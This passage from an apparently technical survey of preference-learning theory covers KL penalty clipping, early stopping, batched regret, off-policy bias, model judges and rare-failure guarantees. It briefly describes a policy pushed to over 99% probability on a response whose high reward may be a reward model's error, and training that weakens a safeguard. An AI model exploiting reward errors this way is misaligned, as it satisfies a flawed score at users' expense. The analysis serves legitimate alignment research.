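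The rule minimizes error in measuring a policy, but clipping also changes which policy is best. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the reference policy gives that response once in a million tries. At β = 0.1, the exact penalty makes the optimal probability of that response about 2%. With clipping at τ = 5, the penalty for always giving it is only 0.5, and the optimal probability exceeds 99%. Clipping removes the limit on probability ratios that the greedy-sampling proofs rely on. This is dangerous if the high reward is a reward model's error, though harmless if the reward is correct.

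Some methods also change β during training. *Lecture 10* describes a controller from 2019 that raised β when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below it. Each change in β changes the Gibbs policy, so regret against one fixed Gibbs policy no longer matches the training objective.

Several recipes for training reasoning models, including DAPO, drop the KL term. This makes η infinite, so every logarithmic bound with a factor of η becomes vacuous. The theorem of Wu, Shi and colleagues also holds when forward KL or the mixed KL and χ² penalty replaces the KL term, but it does not cover training with no penalty.

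Stopping early can partly replace the KL penalty. Without the penalty, each step of the exact natural policy gradient multiplies a response's probability by e^(αr) and renormalizes, where α is the learning rate. After t steps, the policy is the Gibbs policy for β = 1/(αt), so tripling the number of steps divides the effective β by three.

GRPO doesn't follow this formula exactly, but Olmo 3's longer run shows a similar trade-off. Between 750 and 2,300 steps, the model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following, and from 72.5 to 78.1 on the AIME 2025 math competition. But its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 74.2 to 69.1, a drop of about four times the benchmark's typical standard deviation between runs. Testing whether a KL penalty prevents this drop would require a matching run with a different KL weight.

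### Batches and old samples

The theorems usually assume that the learner updates its policy after every label, while labeling projects collect thousands of labels at a time. Batched-bandit theory shows that a learner can achieve √T regret over T rounds with very few updates. When there are only a few actions, the estimation error after t rounds is about 1/√t, so if the next batch ends at round t′, its regret is at most about t′/√t. Setting this bound equal to √T gives t′ = √(T·t), so the batches end after T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) rounds, and so on.

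In a run of a million rounds, the first four batches end after 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 rounds, and a fifth can cover the rest. The number of batches needed grows only like log log T, where T is the number of rounds. Each batch must still try every action that might be the best.

Logarithmic regret requires more updates. When the loss per round is about η/t, a batch that runs from round t to round t′ adds at most about η·t′/t to the regret. If each batch doubles the total number of rounds, this bound stays near 2η per batch, and about 20 batches cover a million rounds. If the batches instead end after 100, 10,000 and a million rounds, each of the last two adds about 100η. Experiments with three rounds of labeling, such as those on XPO and SE-POPO, therefore offer little chance to observe a logarithmic rate.

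Old comparisons remain valid for fitting a reward, because a judgment between two responses does not depend on which policy wrote them. Their only disadvantage is that they may cover the current policy's responses poorly. Policy gradients are more sensitive to old samples. With one logit per response, suppose the samples come from an earlier policy π_old and training does not reweight them. Adding a constant c to every reward then adds

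c · ( π_old(y) − π(y) )

to the average gradient for y's logit. A positive constant pulls the policy back towards the old one, and a negative constant pushes it further away. The choice of baseline no longer affects only the noise.

Weighting each response by π/π_old removes the bias, but the weights can be very large. If every token's probability rises by 1%, the probability of a 1,000-token response rises by a factor of about 21,000. PPO and GRPO weight and clip each token separately, which limits the noise but leaves some bias. *WildTrace* has a mild version of this problem because it uses four minibatches per update, and the policy that generated the samples has already changed by the later minibatches.

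### When a model replaces the human judge

The experiments that test these theorems rarely use human judgments. VPO, XPO, SE-POPO and SEA learned from labels from other models. Gao and colleagues, and later Aouad and colleagues, used a reward model as the true reward. In the experiments on χPO, HyPO and RLOO, a GPT-4 model judged the results.

Using a reward model to supply the labels makes experiments affordable, but it also makes several assumptions easier to satisfy. The true reward is then itself a neural network, often with a similar architecture to the one being trained, so the reward class is much more likely to contain a close match. Giving each response a single score rules out cyclic preferences, and if the labeler always picks the response with the higher score, the labels have no random noise. An algorithm that performs well under these conditions may do worse when its labels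 come from people who disagree, change their minds or skim long answers.

### Rare failures and new prompts

Regret is a sum of losses, so the average can be small even when a few losses are large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an average shortfall of 0.01 could mean that every answer is slightly worse than it should be, or that one answer in a hundred is as bad as possible. A guarantee that holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" doesn't rule out the second case, because δ bounds the chance that the guarantee fails for the whole training run, not the chance of a bad answer.

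A bounded reward can also understate how serious a failure is. On a scale from 0 to 1, deleting a user's files can score at most one point below a perfect answer, and a useless but harmless answer may score almost as low. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a failure occurs less than once in a million answers takes about 3 million independent test answers without a failure.

Ai2 (2026) warns that preference training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard in a particular context. Olmo 3's scores show a milder trade-off. The DPO stage raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 69.1 to 78.6, but its score on IFEval, another instruction-following test, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

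Regret also counts losses during training, whereas users interact with the final policy. The standard way to turn a regret bound into a deployment guarantee is to pick one of the T training policies at random, which gives an expected shortfall of Regret(T)/T on prompts from the same distribution. Developers instead deploy a checkpoint that did well in tests, so its test score may be partly due to luck. For a developer choosing among M fixed checkpoints, Tang and colleagues account for this by adding log M to the logarithm in the sampling-error term. With 23 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, that term grows by about 27%.

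Li and colleagues' bound of order 1/√n addresses new prompts more directly. Its central assumption is a *feature-coverage condition*. Let V be the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's responses to each training prompt, averaged over the n prompts. The condition requires the feature vector of every possible prompt-response pair to be a linear combination of V's columns plus a remainder whose length shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

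The gradient of the training objective is V(θ* − θ), where θ* is the true weight vector, so training can't correct an error in a direction that V maps to zero. Suppose one feature records whether a response deletes files, and it varies only on prompts that give the model access to a file system. If such prompts make up one in a million, a set of 33,000 has only about a 3% chance of including one. If the set includes none, training on it can't correct the feature's weight.

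Under this condition, the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features, but its constant depends on the ratio between V's largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues, and this ratio can be very large. Li and colleagues found the predicted 1/√n rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features.

The optimization part of the bound is far from practice. Matching the 1/√n rate takes about n² steps of full gradient ascent or n⁴ stochastic steps. With n = 33,000 prompts, that is about 10⁹ or 10¹⁸ steps. The stochastic bound's T^(−1/8) factor is 0.44 after 750 steps and 0.38 after 2,300. The theorem applies to the checkpoint with the smallest gradient, which may not be the last one or the one with the best test scores.

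### Can a loose bound still guide design?

Theorists can argue that a bound whose constants are useless in practice may still help researchers see which factors matter and design a better algorithm. The experimental evidence for this is mixed so far.

The clearest successes are χPO, HyPO and Razin and colleagues' score for finding harmful preference pairs. In each case, the theory identified a specific failure of DPO, and the proposed change reduced it.

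XPO and VPO, which use exploration bonuses, have guarantees but brought small or inconsistent gains. SEA saved more labels, although its practical version has no regret bound. The logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling mostly explain a practice developers already used.

Some of the most useful theoretical results are direct analyses of an algorithm's update rule rather than learning bounds. Dr. GRPO came from examining what GRPO's formula rewards, and RLOO relies on a short proof that its baseline adds no bias. These results don't assume a realizable reward class or a large number of rounds, so actual training has fewer assumptions to violate.

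A bound can also give misleading advice if it measures the wrong quantity. Tang and colleagues derive the best number of responses per prompt for a fixed computing budget as

K = max( 1, (c_prompt/c_response)^(2/3) ),

where c_prompt is the cost of processing a prompt and c_response the cost of generating one response. Eight responses per prompt would be optimal only if processing the prompt cost about 23 times as much as writing a response. With long reasoning answers, the formula recommends one response per prompt. That is sensible for estimating a policy's average score, but GRPO would learn nothing from it, because a response's advantage is always zero when there are no others to compare it with.
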